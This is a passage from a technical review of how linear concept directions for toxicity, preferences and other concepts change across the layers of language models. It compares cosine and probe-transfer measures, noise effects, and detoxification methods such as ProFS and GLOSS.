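Haufe and colleagues give a numerical example that we can treat as a change between two layers. The class averages differ by 3 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. Suppose the noise in the two coordinates is uncorrelated at layer 10. The best detector is then (1, 0). At layer 11, the noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The averages still differ by (3, 0), but the best detector is now (1, 2), which is 63 degrees away from the old one. The old detector still works well at layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with more than 0.99 for the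 new one.

Noise in real models does change in this way. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the covariance matrices of activations at different layers of Pythia-12B. After they removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 and dominated the comparison, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers before it.

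They were trying to repair the vocabulary readout, which often failed in the middle of a model. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, for example, its top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The tuned lens adds a learned translation before the readout:

scores = E · norm(Ah + c)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector c, and E is the output embedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues trained A and c to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the plain readout in every model they tested.

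A translation fitted at one layer also worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78), as one would expect if changes in noise make linear maps transfer badly. But layers that are farther apart also differ more in almost every other way, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

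The tuned lens was early evidence that layers represent the same information differently, but it can't show how the difference arises. Oskin points out that a learned map uses only the resulting activations, which would be identical whether the model had rotated old content or added new content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a translation trained to match the final prediction may hide the intermediate steps behind that prediction.

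### Many directions that fit the same texts

Some of the apparent change comes from how the direction is estimated. When activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, many different directions can separate the two classes perfectly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression without a penalty correctly classified every training example for all 148 concepts tested. In that case, training approaches the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. If different examples are nearest at the next layer, the direction can change a lot without any loss of accuracy.

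*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains probes with 2,049 parameters each on only 64 sentences, so it checks whether each probe's direction is stable. It retrains the probe on 200 random resamples of the sentence pairs and counts the direction as stable if the resampled directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This check is somewhat lenient because each resample draws pairs with replacement from the original set and typically includes about 63% of them, so the directions share much of their training data.

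Split-half agreement is the cosine between two directions fitted at the same layer, each to a different half of the texts. If it is 0.70, two layers with the same underlying direction should also give a cosine of about 0.70 when each layer's direction is estimated from a different half. A researcher who found that value might wrongly conclude that the direction had turned by 46 degrees between the layers.

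### Cosine and transfer measure different things

Researchers usually compare layers in one of two ways. One is the cross-layer cosine, which is the cosine similarity between the directions fitted for one concept at two layers. The other is probe transfer, which means applying a probe trained on one layer, without changing it, to activations from another layer and measuring how well it performs.

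Suppose that at an early layer, toxic and harmless texts differ by 2 on average along axis a, and scores along that axis have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A probe along axis a then has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. Later layers add a gap of 6 along a second axis, b, without changing the scores along axis a. The mean difference is now (2, 6), which has a length of 6.32, so its cosine with the old direction is 2/6.32 = 0.32. The old probe's AUROC is still 0.92, because it reads only axis a.

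If the later layers also write unrelated material along a and raise the standard deviation in that direction to 4, the old probe's AUROC falls to Φ(2/(4√2)), or 0.64, while the cosine stays the same.

| What the later layers do | New mean difference | Cosine with the old one | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Write a gap of 6 along b | (2, 6) | 0.32 | 0.92 |
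| Write a gap of 6 along b and raise the noise along a to 4 | (2, 6) | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Only raise the noise along a to 4 | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Write a gap of 6 along b and erase the gap along a | (0, 6) | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A low cosine can therefore go with perfect transfer, and a perfect cosine with poor transfer. The general formula makes the reason clear. If the old direction w has length 1, the gap it finds at the new layer is

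w · Δ′ = |Δ′| × cos(w, Δ′)

and the AUROC depends on this gap divided by the noise along w. The cosine leaves out both the length of the new mean difference and the noise. In the second row, the mean difference has become about three times as long, which exactly makes up for the lower cosine.

Cosine similarity is the better measure of whether two layers' mean differences point the same way. To find out whether a probe trained on one layer still works on another, researchers have to test it there.

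Growth of the stream can also change the error rates of a probe with a fixed threshold. Suppose harmless texts score 1 on average and toxic texts score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2. The probe flags 16% of harmless texts and misses 16% of toxic ones. If every activation doubles in length, the averages become 2 and 6 and the standard deviation becomes 2. With the threshold still at 2, the probe flags half of the harmless texts and misses 2% of the toxic ones. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, because doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the stream grows by different amounts for different texts, the ranking can change too.

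### A turn that all concepts share

The evidence suggests that much of the change in a concept's direction between layers is common to all directions, not specific to that concept. Gangloff found that a mathematical concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, an angle of 26 to 28 degrees, and that the similarity decayed over about 10 to 11 layers. Gangloff then built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their vectors reflected only which texts happened to be drawn, but they had the same adjacent-layer cosines, and their similarity decayed over the same number of layers.

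Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of the concepts. A cosine of 0.9 between adjacent layers is also no evidence that a direction is meaningful, since the control's directions, computed as differences between random groups of texts, have cosines just as high.

The control also helps explain why the split-half agreement of the concept vectors was only about 0.70 in the middle layers, lower than the cosine between adjacent layers. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so the accidental features of those texts persisted in the residual stream along with the concept and raised the cross-layer cosine. Split-half agreement compares vectors computed from different texts, so these features don't raise it.

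If all directions turn together, a single map should predict how they turn. Gangloff fitted a linear map between two layers using 75% of the concepts, allowing only rotations and reflections of the space their vectors span, and tested it on the remaining 25%. The table gives the range of cosines between predicted and actual vectors across the four models.

| Distance between layers | Assuming no change | Using the shared map |
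|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| 4 layers | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The map had never used the held-out concepts, so its success means that their vectors turned in much the same way as the others. The relations between concepts also stayed almost constant, as the similarities between all pairs of concepts at one layer had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with those at another. Gangloff warns that the shared texts could inflate both results. The vectors turned unevenly, with the cosines between layers falling into three blocks whose boundaries were at about 25% and 70% of each model's depth.

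Oskin found a similar turn of about 29 degrees per layer in much smaller models. Oskin estimated one rotation per layer from about 250,000 ordinary activations, without fitting it to concepts, and then applied it to the concept directions. The rotation accounted for 93% of the variation in the directions' positions at the next layer, compared with 76% for assuming that they had not moved.

A shared turn may seem hard to reconcile with Oskin's other finding, that layers mostly add new content. But additions can produce a turn. If a layer's output is roughly Ah, where A is a fixed matrix, the layer changes h to (I + A)h. In two dimensions, take

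A = [0, −0.55; 0.55, 0]

This gives every vector a perpendicular component 0.55 times its original length, which turns it by 29 degrees and makes it 14% longer. A symmetric A would only stretch or shrink the space along fixed axes and would not rotate the concepts as a group. Oskin found that the measured A was almost as far from symmetric as a random matrix. That isn't surprising, because a layer reads the stream with one set of weights and writes to it with another, and the architecture doesn't tie the two together. The direction for toxicity can therefore turn even if no layer treats toxicity differently from other concepts.

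*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that directions also turn for other concepts, across 29 models. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that directions for risk-taking turned with depth, while the relations between them held at every layer. One direction, based on a risk-taking persona, turned much less than the rest, and its vectors from layers 14 to 16 apart still had a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5. To compare two concepts, the study calculates their cosine at each layer and then averages the results. Averaging each concept's vectors over the layers first would combine nearly perpendicular vectors and could hide a relationship that is present at every layer.

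## How far concept directions turn across layers

Studies differ on how much a concept's direction changes with depth. In James Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a region of the model is 0.285, an angle of 73 degrees. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) describe a direction for a model's preferences as "a single axis held stable across most of the network". The two studies measured different things, and neither measure fully captures how a direction turns.

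### Measuring a turn

The cosine between the directions at adjacent layers measures how far a concept direction turns in one layer, but it does not determine how far the direction turns over many layers. Suppose every adjacent cosine is 0.9, a turn of about 26 degrees. If each layer turns the direction towards a new dimension, the cosine between the first and last directions after n layers is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after ten. If every layer turns it the same way within one plane, the angles add up and the direction has reversed after about seven layers. If the layers turn it back and forth, it may stay close to where it began.

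The cosine between a concept's directions at two distant layers measures how far the direction turned overall, but not how that turn was spread across the layers between them. One sudden turn and ten gradual ones can produce the same cosine. Researchers therefore often compute the cosine for every pair of layers and arrange the results in a matrix, where consecutive layers with similar directions form a block of high values.

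A transfer matrix has the same layout, but each cell gives the performance of a probe fitted at one layer and tested at another. The diagonal shows how each probe performs at its own layer. Unlike a cosine matrix, a transfer matrix need not be symmetric. A probe from layer 10 may work at layer 20 while the probe from layer 20 fails at layer 10, for example because it relies on a component that is only added after layer 10. Low values off the diagonal are evidence that the direction turns only if the values on the diagonal are high, since a probe that fails at its own layer has not learned a usable direction.

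Estimation noise lowers all these cosines, and split-half agreement shows by how much. If the errors at two layers are independent and roughly perpendicular to everything else, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the split-half agreements at the two layers, and each direction comes from as many texts as one of the halves. With an agreement of 0.97 at one layer and 0.30 at the other, a direction that had not turned at all would give a cosine of 0.54. Using the same texts at every layer raises the measured cosine, as it did in Gangloff's study.

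Cosines also depend on how researchers scale the activations. Many divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. Suppose a probe's direction is (1, 1) in the original coordinates at two layers. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 at the earlier layer, but the second coordinate's rises to 5 at the later layer. The probe's weights on the rescaled activations are then (1, 1) at the earlier layer and (1, 5) at the later one. Their cosine is 0.83, an apparent turn of 34 degrees, although the direction in the original coordinates is the same. When comparing two models, Tsatsos avoided this problem by dividing both models' activations by one model's standard deviations.

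### Geometric Evolution Maps

Henry studied 17 concepts in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts included sentiment, negation, deception and threat severity, but not toxicity. Language models wrote about 250 pairs of passages for each concept. One passage in each pair expressed the concept and the other covered the same topic without it. The concept's direction at each layer was the mean difference between the paired passages' activations at the last token.

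Henry divided each model into regions based on how well each layer separated the two classes, measured as the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. This separation rises and falls with depth. Henry placed the boundaries at the low points between peaks, so the regions together cover the whole model. A concept had 2.2 regions per model on average.

The cosine between a concept's directions at a region's first and last layers averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of concept and model. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them and below 0.1 in 15.4%. The average was lowest in the smallest GPT-2 (0.103) and GPT-2 medium (0.104), and highest in Qwen2.5-3B (0.489). Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.205. The directions turned unevenly, and the sharpest turn between adjacent layers averaged about 52 degrees.

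To estimate noise, Henry measured split-half agreement in seven of the models and found an average of 0.970. Henry measured this at the layer with the best separation, where the direction is easiest to estimate, so the comparison may overstate the turning relative to noise. The direction is usually hard to estimate well at a region's first layer. Nearly half of the regions start at the model's first layer, where the last token has received information about the earlier words through only one attention block.

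As a rough estimate from the formula above, noise alone would reduce the cosine of a direction that had not turned to 0.285 only if the agreement at the first layer were about 0.08. Agreement that low is unlikely to be typical, so most of the turning is probably real, but the true angle could be well below 73 degrees.

The average also depends on where the region boundaries fall. A direction can turn more across a wider region, and the correlation between a region's width and its cosine was −0.53. Averaging over individual regions instead of over combinations of concept and model raises the average from 0.285 to 0.342. Henry used the software's default settings to find the regions and did not test others.

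Another limitation is that Henry took the absolute value of every cosine, which makes a complete reversal of direction indistinguishable from no turn. Henry's reason was that the sign only reflects which class is labelled positive, but the labels are the same at every layer. A change of sign would therefore be a real reversal, and a probe trained before it would rank the two classes backwards after it.

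The Gemma family needed far more data than the other model families. In Gemma-2-2B, split-half agreement was only 0.760, although trained probes could still separate the classes well. Henry attributes this to the model spreading the difference between the classes over many more dimensions, which makes the average difference harder to estimate. The agreement between two estimates from n pairs each is roughly 1/(1 + c/n), and Henry's fits give c values of 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2B. An agreement of 0.95 therefore requires 19c pairs per estimate, or about 60 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma-2-2B.

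These results come from the paper's second version, released in August 2026, which withdraws several claims made in May. One was that a direction stays stable once it reaches the end of a region. The first version reported an average cosine of 0.942 between the direction at a region's last layer and the direction one layer later. But 45% of regions end at the model's last layer, and for those Henry had compared the direction with itself, which gives a cosine of exactly 1. The average over the other regions is 0.828, a turn of 34 degrees in one layer. That is more than the 26 to 28 degrees that Gangloff found between adjacent layers for mathematical concepts, so calling the direction "settled" overstates its stability.

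### Removing directions before and after the turn

Henry also tested whether a direction taken from the end of a region is better than one taken while the direction is still turning. One version projected out the direction from each region's last layer, applying the projection one layer later where possible, and the other projected out the direction at each region's separation peak. Henry then measured how much class separation remained at the model's last layer. The directions from the ends of regions removed more class separation in 341 of the 493 combinations (69.2%).

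However, the ends of regions are also deeper in the model, where fewer layers remain to restore the concept after it is removed. Henry therefore compared each of these layers with another at a similar depth, chosen without regard to where the turning ended. The advantage almost disappeared, with the directions from the ends of regions winning in 263 combinations (53.3%), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

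The first version of the paper had reached the opposite conclusion because its control was flawed. It compared removing the direction at the end of every region, about 2.6 layers on average, with removing it at a single, much shallower layer. When Henry reran that comparison for the second version, removal at the ends of regions worked better 94.5% of the time. Nearly all of that advantage came from removing the direction at more layers and at deeper ones.

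The corrected control is still imperfect. No layer follows a model's last one, so in 453 combinations at least one comparison layer had to come from inside a region. The result also depends somewhat on the choice of models. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, removing the direction often increased the separation, for reasons Henry could not identify. Without those two models and the two Gemma-2 models, the success rate was 61.2%, which was significant by one of Henry's two tests (p = 0.037) but not by the other (p = 0.104).

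Depth is therefore the best explanation for the original advantage. Turning still causes problems when someone uses a direction at a distant layer, but this experiment did not test that. Henry fitted each direction close to the layer where it was removed, and a direction can be right for its own layer even if the concept's direction changes later.

### Blocks of layers with similar directions

Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks and converted its choices into a preference score for each task. They then trained linear probes to predict the score from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and fitted probes at 20 layers spaced about three apart, from layer 2 to layer 59 of 62.

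Probes could predict preferences from almost every layer. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose to 0.825 at layer 32. But the probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, every pair of probes had a cosine of at least 0.5, and neighbouring probes had cosines of at least 0.8.

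Transfer followed the same pattern. A probe from one late layer predicted preferences at other late layers almost as well as at its own, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers. The low cosines therefore can't be explained by later layers adding a larger signal along a new direction while leaving the early one readable. By the late layers, the early direction predicted preferences much less well, either because later layers had erased the signal along it or because they had added noise.

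The late group is less uniform than "a single axis" suggests, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. But the cosines don't keep falling with distance. If each step turned the direction towards a new dimension, ten steps with a cosine of 0.8 each would leave a cosine of only 0.11. A shared axis plus a different component at each layer would fit the pattern. If every late direction were 45 degrees from the shared axis and the layer-specific components were unrelated, any two directions would have a cosine of cos²(45°) = 0.5. A probe from one layer could then work at another by using the shared component.

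Some of the difference between layers may also come from the choice of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues left out one of their five task collections and refitted both the preference scores and the layer-32 probe, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original, so changing the data could turn the direction by as much as 45 degrees within a single layer.

The boundary between the groups coincides with a change in what the model does at the end-of-message token. Gilg and colleagues showed the model the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activation at that token, and pasted it into the original run. Pasting it at any single layer up to layer 24 almost never changed the model's choice. The effect grew over layers 25 to 27, and pasting at layers 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. The late direction may therefore appear when the model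 writes its evaluation of the tasks to this token.

Steering worked at earlier layers, between 17 and 26, and had the largest effect at layer 23. Gilg and colleagues took the probe direction from layer 32 and, at layer 23, added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Across six personas, the probability of choosing the favoured task ranged from about 0.05 to 0.95, depending on the sign. A direction can therefore be useful for steering outside the layers where it is easiest to read. But projecting out the direction left at least 98% of choices unchanged, so the model did not depend on it alone.

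The layers of a much smaller model split even more sharply into two blocks. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. At each layer, they fitted 243 probes, each to detect whether a particular digit was already in a particular row, column or box. Probes fitted at any layer from 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on activations from the others in that range, but probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer.

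The early blocks in the Sudoku model and in Gemma mean different things. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the Sudoku model has not yet computed the state of the board in layers 1 to 3, so it has no accurate early direction that could turn. In Gemma, the early probes did predict preferences at their own layers.

Their score may also exaggerate the break, because it required a whole set of answers to be correct. If nine independent answers are each right 90% of the time, all nine are right only 39% of the time. Poorly set thresholds can also lower the score. When they applied the probes to later moves in the same puzzle, the score fell towards zero while the AUROC stayed at 1.0 for the middle layers. As the grid filled up, more of the correct answers became "yes", but the probes still used thresholds suited to a nearly empty grid. The same problem could lower the results for transfer between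 layers, for which they report only the stricter score.

### The same layer before and after reinforcement learning

Training can also turn a concept's direction at a given layer. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At each of the 28 layers, Nabi computed the direction that separates 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length.

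The cosine between the two models' mean differences at the same layer averaged 0.453, an angle of 63 degrees. Trained probes gave almost the same average, 0.445. The cosine between directions was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a low of 0.17 around layer 15, and then rose somewhat. By contrast, the cosine between the two models' activations on the same question was 0.987 at layer 1 and 0.489 at the last layer.

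Directions fitted to each model separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00 before and after training, so the information survived. Nabi did not test the original direction on the retrained model, where it might still have worked. If the gap between the class averages kept its length, the gap measured along a direction at a cosine of 0.45 to it would be 45% as large. In the original model, the classes were so far apart at layer 18 that their scores hardly overlapped. Whether the smaller gap is enough to separate them depends on the noise along the old direction in the new model.

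The task was also very easy. A classifier that used only the words in each question had an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may largely separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia. Nabi did not run the reinforcement learning, and the public version may differ from the original in other ways. The study shows that a direction can change a great deal without any loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence about how much GRPO turns directions in general.

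In Nabi's results, the concept direction also depends on the fitting method. Within the original model, the mean difference and the trained probe had an average cosine of 0.85 at the same layer. This fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, where both separated the classes almost perfectly. In Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, the mean difference and the Soft-AUC direction were between 1 and 25 degrees apart at the same layer.

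### Can a direction both turn and be stable?

The table sets the results for preferences beside those for Henry's 17 concepts and Gangloff's mathematical ones.

| Directions | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differences, 17 concepts | First and last layer of a region | 0.285 on average |
| Mean differences, 17 concepts | Last layer of a region and the next layer | 0.828 on average |
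| Mean differences, mathematical concepts | Four layers apart | 0.58–0.79 |
| Preference probes | About three layers apart, late | At least 0.8 |
| Preference probes | Any two late layers | At least 0.5 |
| Preference probes | Early and late | Near 0 |

The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Henry treats a cosine below 0.5 as a substantial rotation, while Gilg and colleagues treat cosines just above 0.5 as one stable axis. They also compare layers that are different distances apart. With 2.2 regions per concept, a region in a 32-layer model spans about 14 layers. If each layer turns the direction towards a new dimension, a cosine of 0.91 between adjacent layers is enough to reduce the cosine between the region's first and last layers to 0.285. Over three layers it would give 0.75, not far below the values for neighbouring late preference probes.

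The depth range explains some of the remaining difference. Henry's average combines early and late regions, whereas the stable preference axis begins about two-fifths of the way through Gemma. The span from there to the last layer tested is just over half of the model, so "most of the network" slightly overstates it. In Henry's data, directions also seem to turn more slowly in later layers. The average cosine across the end of a region was 0.814 for the first region, then 0.844, 0.863 and 0.905 for the next three, although the last figure is based on only 12 measurements.

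A real difference remains, because the late preference probes kept a cosine of at least 0.5 over 30 layers, while the similarity of Gangloff's mathematical directions decayed over 10 or 11. The type of concept may explain this, since a model's evaluation of a task is useful when it is about to answer, whereas the topic of a passage may matter less for predicting the next word. The estimator could also matter, since a ridge probe accounts for noise that the mean difference ignores. No experiment has separated these explanations by applying both methods to both kinds of concept in the same model.

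Noise could also explain part of the difference. Henry measured split-half agreement only at separation peaks, and Gilg and colleagues report refitted directions only for layer 32. Without such checks at every layer, we cannot tell how much of a low cosine at an early layer comes from the direction turning rather than from a poor estimate of it.

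## Where toxicity sits across layers

One team concluded that each layer needs its own toxicity direction, while another concluded that all layers share a small set of directions. Some researchers find toxicity mainly in early layers, and others find it mainly in late ones. Much of the disagreement in these studies comes from differences in what they measured.

### A separate direction for each layer

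In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) fitted toxicity probes at multiple layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using logistic regression on each text's last token. Probe directions from adjacent layers were moderately similar, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Similarity was lowest for the early layers and higher near the output, where the pattern was much like that for preferences in Gemma.

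Some of the apparent change in the probe's direction across layers may come from the method, since the paper reports neither split-half agreement nor probe transfer. The penalty on large weights could also contribute. If it was the same at every layer, it would regularise less as activations in the residual stream grew larger. The fitted direction would then move away from the difference between the toxic and non-toxic means, even if the model represented toxicity in the same way throughout.

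Because the directions differed, they trained the model against a separate one at each of nine layers, three early, three middle and three late. For each toxic text, the loss is

the sum over the nine layers of (wᵢ · hᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the original model's probe direction at layer i and hᵢ is the last token's activation in the model they are training. A second term keeps activations on Wikipedia text pointing the same way as before. Its weight adjusts during training, and its final value ranged from 0.41 in Olmo3-7B to 78 in Mistral-7B.

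The loss leaves out the probe's constant b, so zero is not necessarily a harmless score. If w · h averaged −8 on harmless texts and −5 on toxic ones, the loss would push the toxic scores up towards 0, further from the harmless ones. Training can also reduce the loss by moving the information to another direction, where the original probes would not detect it.

To judge the results, Atil and colleagues combine toxicity on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set with accuracy A on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions:

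score = (1 − toxicity) × (A − 0.25) / 0.75

The table compares their method with RMU, an existing method that pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random vector.

| Model | Unmodified | RMU | Nine-layer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama improved much. The other models gained 0.02 or 0.03, which could be noise, since no error margins are given. Toxicity itself fell by 6% to 24%, compared with 2% to 3% using an objective originally designed to remove dangerous knowledge.

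In Llama, training on one or two layers achieved little, while training on three or more did better on average. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number, and the best groups included middle and late layers. These results support training on several layers, but showing that each layer needs its own direction would require a comparison with a single direction applied at the same nine layers.

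The late layers usually started with the highest losses, which Atil and colleagues interpret as a sign that these layers represent toxicity more strongly. But the loss grows with the square of the activation's length, so doubling that length quadruples the loss even if toxicity is no easier to detect. In Olmo, the late layers' losses rose sharply during training, yet the model became less toxic.

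### A subspace shared by all layers

*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that toxicity occupies a single subspace, spanned by a few directions, that all layers share. A 2026 version, *Projecting Out the Malice*, develops the argument further. The method, GLOSS, builds on ProFS, which finds separate toxic directions at each layer.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS. For pairs of toxic and harmless texts, ProFS subtracts the harmless activation from the toxic one at a given layer. It then removes the component along the average harmless activation, which mostly represents common words such as "the". Singular value decomposition finds the main axes of the remaining differences, and ProFS projects the top few out of that layer's value vectors. With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity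 from 0.480 to 0.268 and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered toxicity to about 0.36. Leaving the common-word component in the directions ProFS deleted raised perplexity to 94.9, and the model wrote nonsense.

Duan and colleagues object both to searching for individual toxic vectors and to finding directions one layer at a time. When they deleted the 500 value vectors closest to a toxicity probe, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that the remaining vectors can combine to recreate toxic content.

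GPT-2 medium's other 97,804 value vectors can almost certainly combine to produce any direction in a 1,024-dimensional space, but that doesn't show that the model combines them that way. Two simpler explanations for the small effect are that the 500 vectors belong to only 0.5% of the neurons, and that deleting the ones with negative activations raises toxicity. In the 2025 version, toxicity sometimes rebounded as the researchers suppressed more vectors, which fits the second explanation.

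They object to layer-by-layer extraction because the top directions from most layers don't promote toxic words. In Qwen3-0.6B, the directions from layers 21 and 22 promote swearwords, but the one from the last layer promotes "Conference" and "Broadcasting". They infer that some layers express toxicity less well than others, so noise dominates the directions from those layers. However, a direction can separate toxic from harmless text without promoting toxic words, particularly in early layers.

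GLOSS has three stages:

1. At each layer, it subtracts MLP outputs on harmless texts from those on paired toxic texts and extracts the main axes of the differences, as ProFS does.
2. It computes each axis's vocabulary readout and scores the axis by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. It keeps the axes from all layers that score well above average, and finds a smaller set of perpendicular directions v₁ to vᵣ that accounts for 75% to 80% of their variation.

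It then edits the MLP output weights W:

W′ = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vᵣvᵣᵀ

The edited MLP blocks can no longer write along these directions, though the attention blocks still can. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit starts at layer 15. The table shows average Detoxify scores on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.424 |
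| DPO | 0.392 | 0.275 | 0.292 | 0.291 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.296 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.214 | 0.228 |
| GLOSS without ranking | 0.298 | 0.305 | 0.248 | 0.267 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 0.413 | 0.473 | 0.414 |

GLOSS reduced toxicity more than the other methods in the table, but it raised perplexity by 5% to 15%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect on toxicity, so the reduction depends on which directions are removed.

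The results give less support to the idea of a shared subspace. Without the bad-word ranking, GLOSS still combined directions from all layers but did worse than ProFS in three of the four models. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on the ranking. The ranking favours directions that promote swearwords, which toxicity classifiers rely on heavily. GLOSS also edited more layers than ProFS in both Qwen models. A fairer comparison would edit the same layers and apply the same ranking within each one.

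### Testing whether a direction transfers

Duan and colleagues' main evidence that layers share a toxic direction is a transfer test. They averaged each layer's activations over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, then added 100 times d, a toxic direction from a middle layer, to the averages at the first and last layers. In both layers, the top tokens in the vocabulary readout changed from ordinary words and word fragments to swearwords.

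This result follows from the readout being linear. With E as the output embedding matrix and x as the average activation,

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

The term 100Ed does not depend on which layer x comes from. Suppose "the" scores 8 and a swearword scores −2 in the readout of x, while in the readout of d they score 0 and 0.3. After 100d is added to x, "the" still scores 8 and the swearword scores 28. The swearword would score higher even at a layer that made no use of d, because no later layer processes the changed activation. A better test would add d at an early layer, run the rest of the model and measure how toxic its text becomes, using other directions of the same length as controls.

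The cosine similarities between directions from different layers are better evidence. The top directions from layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 medium were almost identical, as were those from layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B. In the 2025 version, the five GPT-2 directions with the most bad words in their readouts came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1. Choosing directions by their readouts makes them more likely to be similar, but probably not enough to explain values that high. Several middle and late MLP blocks therefore seem to write nearly the same vector when the text is toxic. Other layers' directions were less similar, which is why the proposed subspace has several dimensions.

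These findings are compatible with the low cosines in Llama, because Duan and colleagues measured what each MLP block adds, while Atil and colleagues measured the residual stream, the running total. For example, if the stream's mean difference is (3, 0) after an early layer and each of the next six layers adds (0, 1), the six additions are identical, so their cosines are all 1. But the stream's mean difference ends at (3, 6), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with (3, 0). The last two totals, (3, 5) and (3, 6), have a cosine above 0.99, so agreement also rises towards the output, as it did in Llama.

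The two studies also used different models, texts and fitting methods, so this is only one possible way to reconcile their results. Testing it would require computing both kinds of direction in one model from the same texts.

### Why toxicity can seem to peak early

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models using about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and Perspective scored all the texts for general toxicity and five more specific attributes, such as threats and profanity. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the prompt or the continuation and fitted linear probes to predict the scores. They evaluated the probes by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over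 the six attributes and six untuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Scenario | Activations from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt's toxicity | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Prompt's toxicity | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Continuation's toxicity | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Highest toxicity among the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

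The correlations generally peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. In later layers, results also varied more between probes fitted to different parts of the data, with the standard deviation rising from 0.006 at layer 1 to 0.038 at layer 23. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure supported the overall pattern.

Averaging over tokens helps probes on early layers, because a probe on averaged embeddings is already a word-count classifier and Perspective's scores depend heavily on particular words. Waldis and colleagues found that attributes tied to single words, such as sexually explicit language, peaked in the lowest layers, while attacks on identity, which depend more on context, peaked around layer 7. Palit and colleagues found that two first-layer features accounted for most of the predictable part of their toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B. One feature responds to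 insults about intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swearwords and slurs.

A last-token probe instead puts early layers at a disadvantage, because the last token has received little information about the earlier words by then. Atil and colleagues report that last-token probes detected toxicity better than averaged ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of pooling can therefore affect which layers seem to represent toxicity best, as it did for harmful intent in Qwen2.5.

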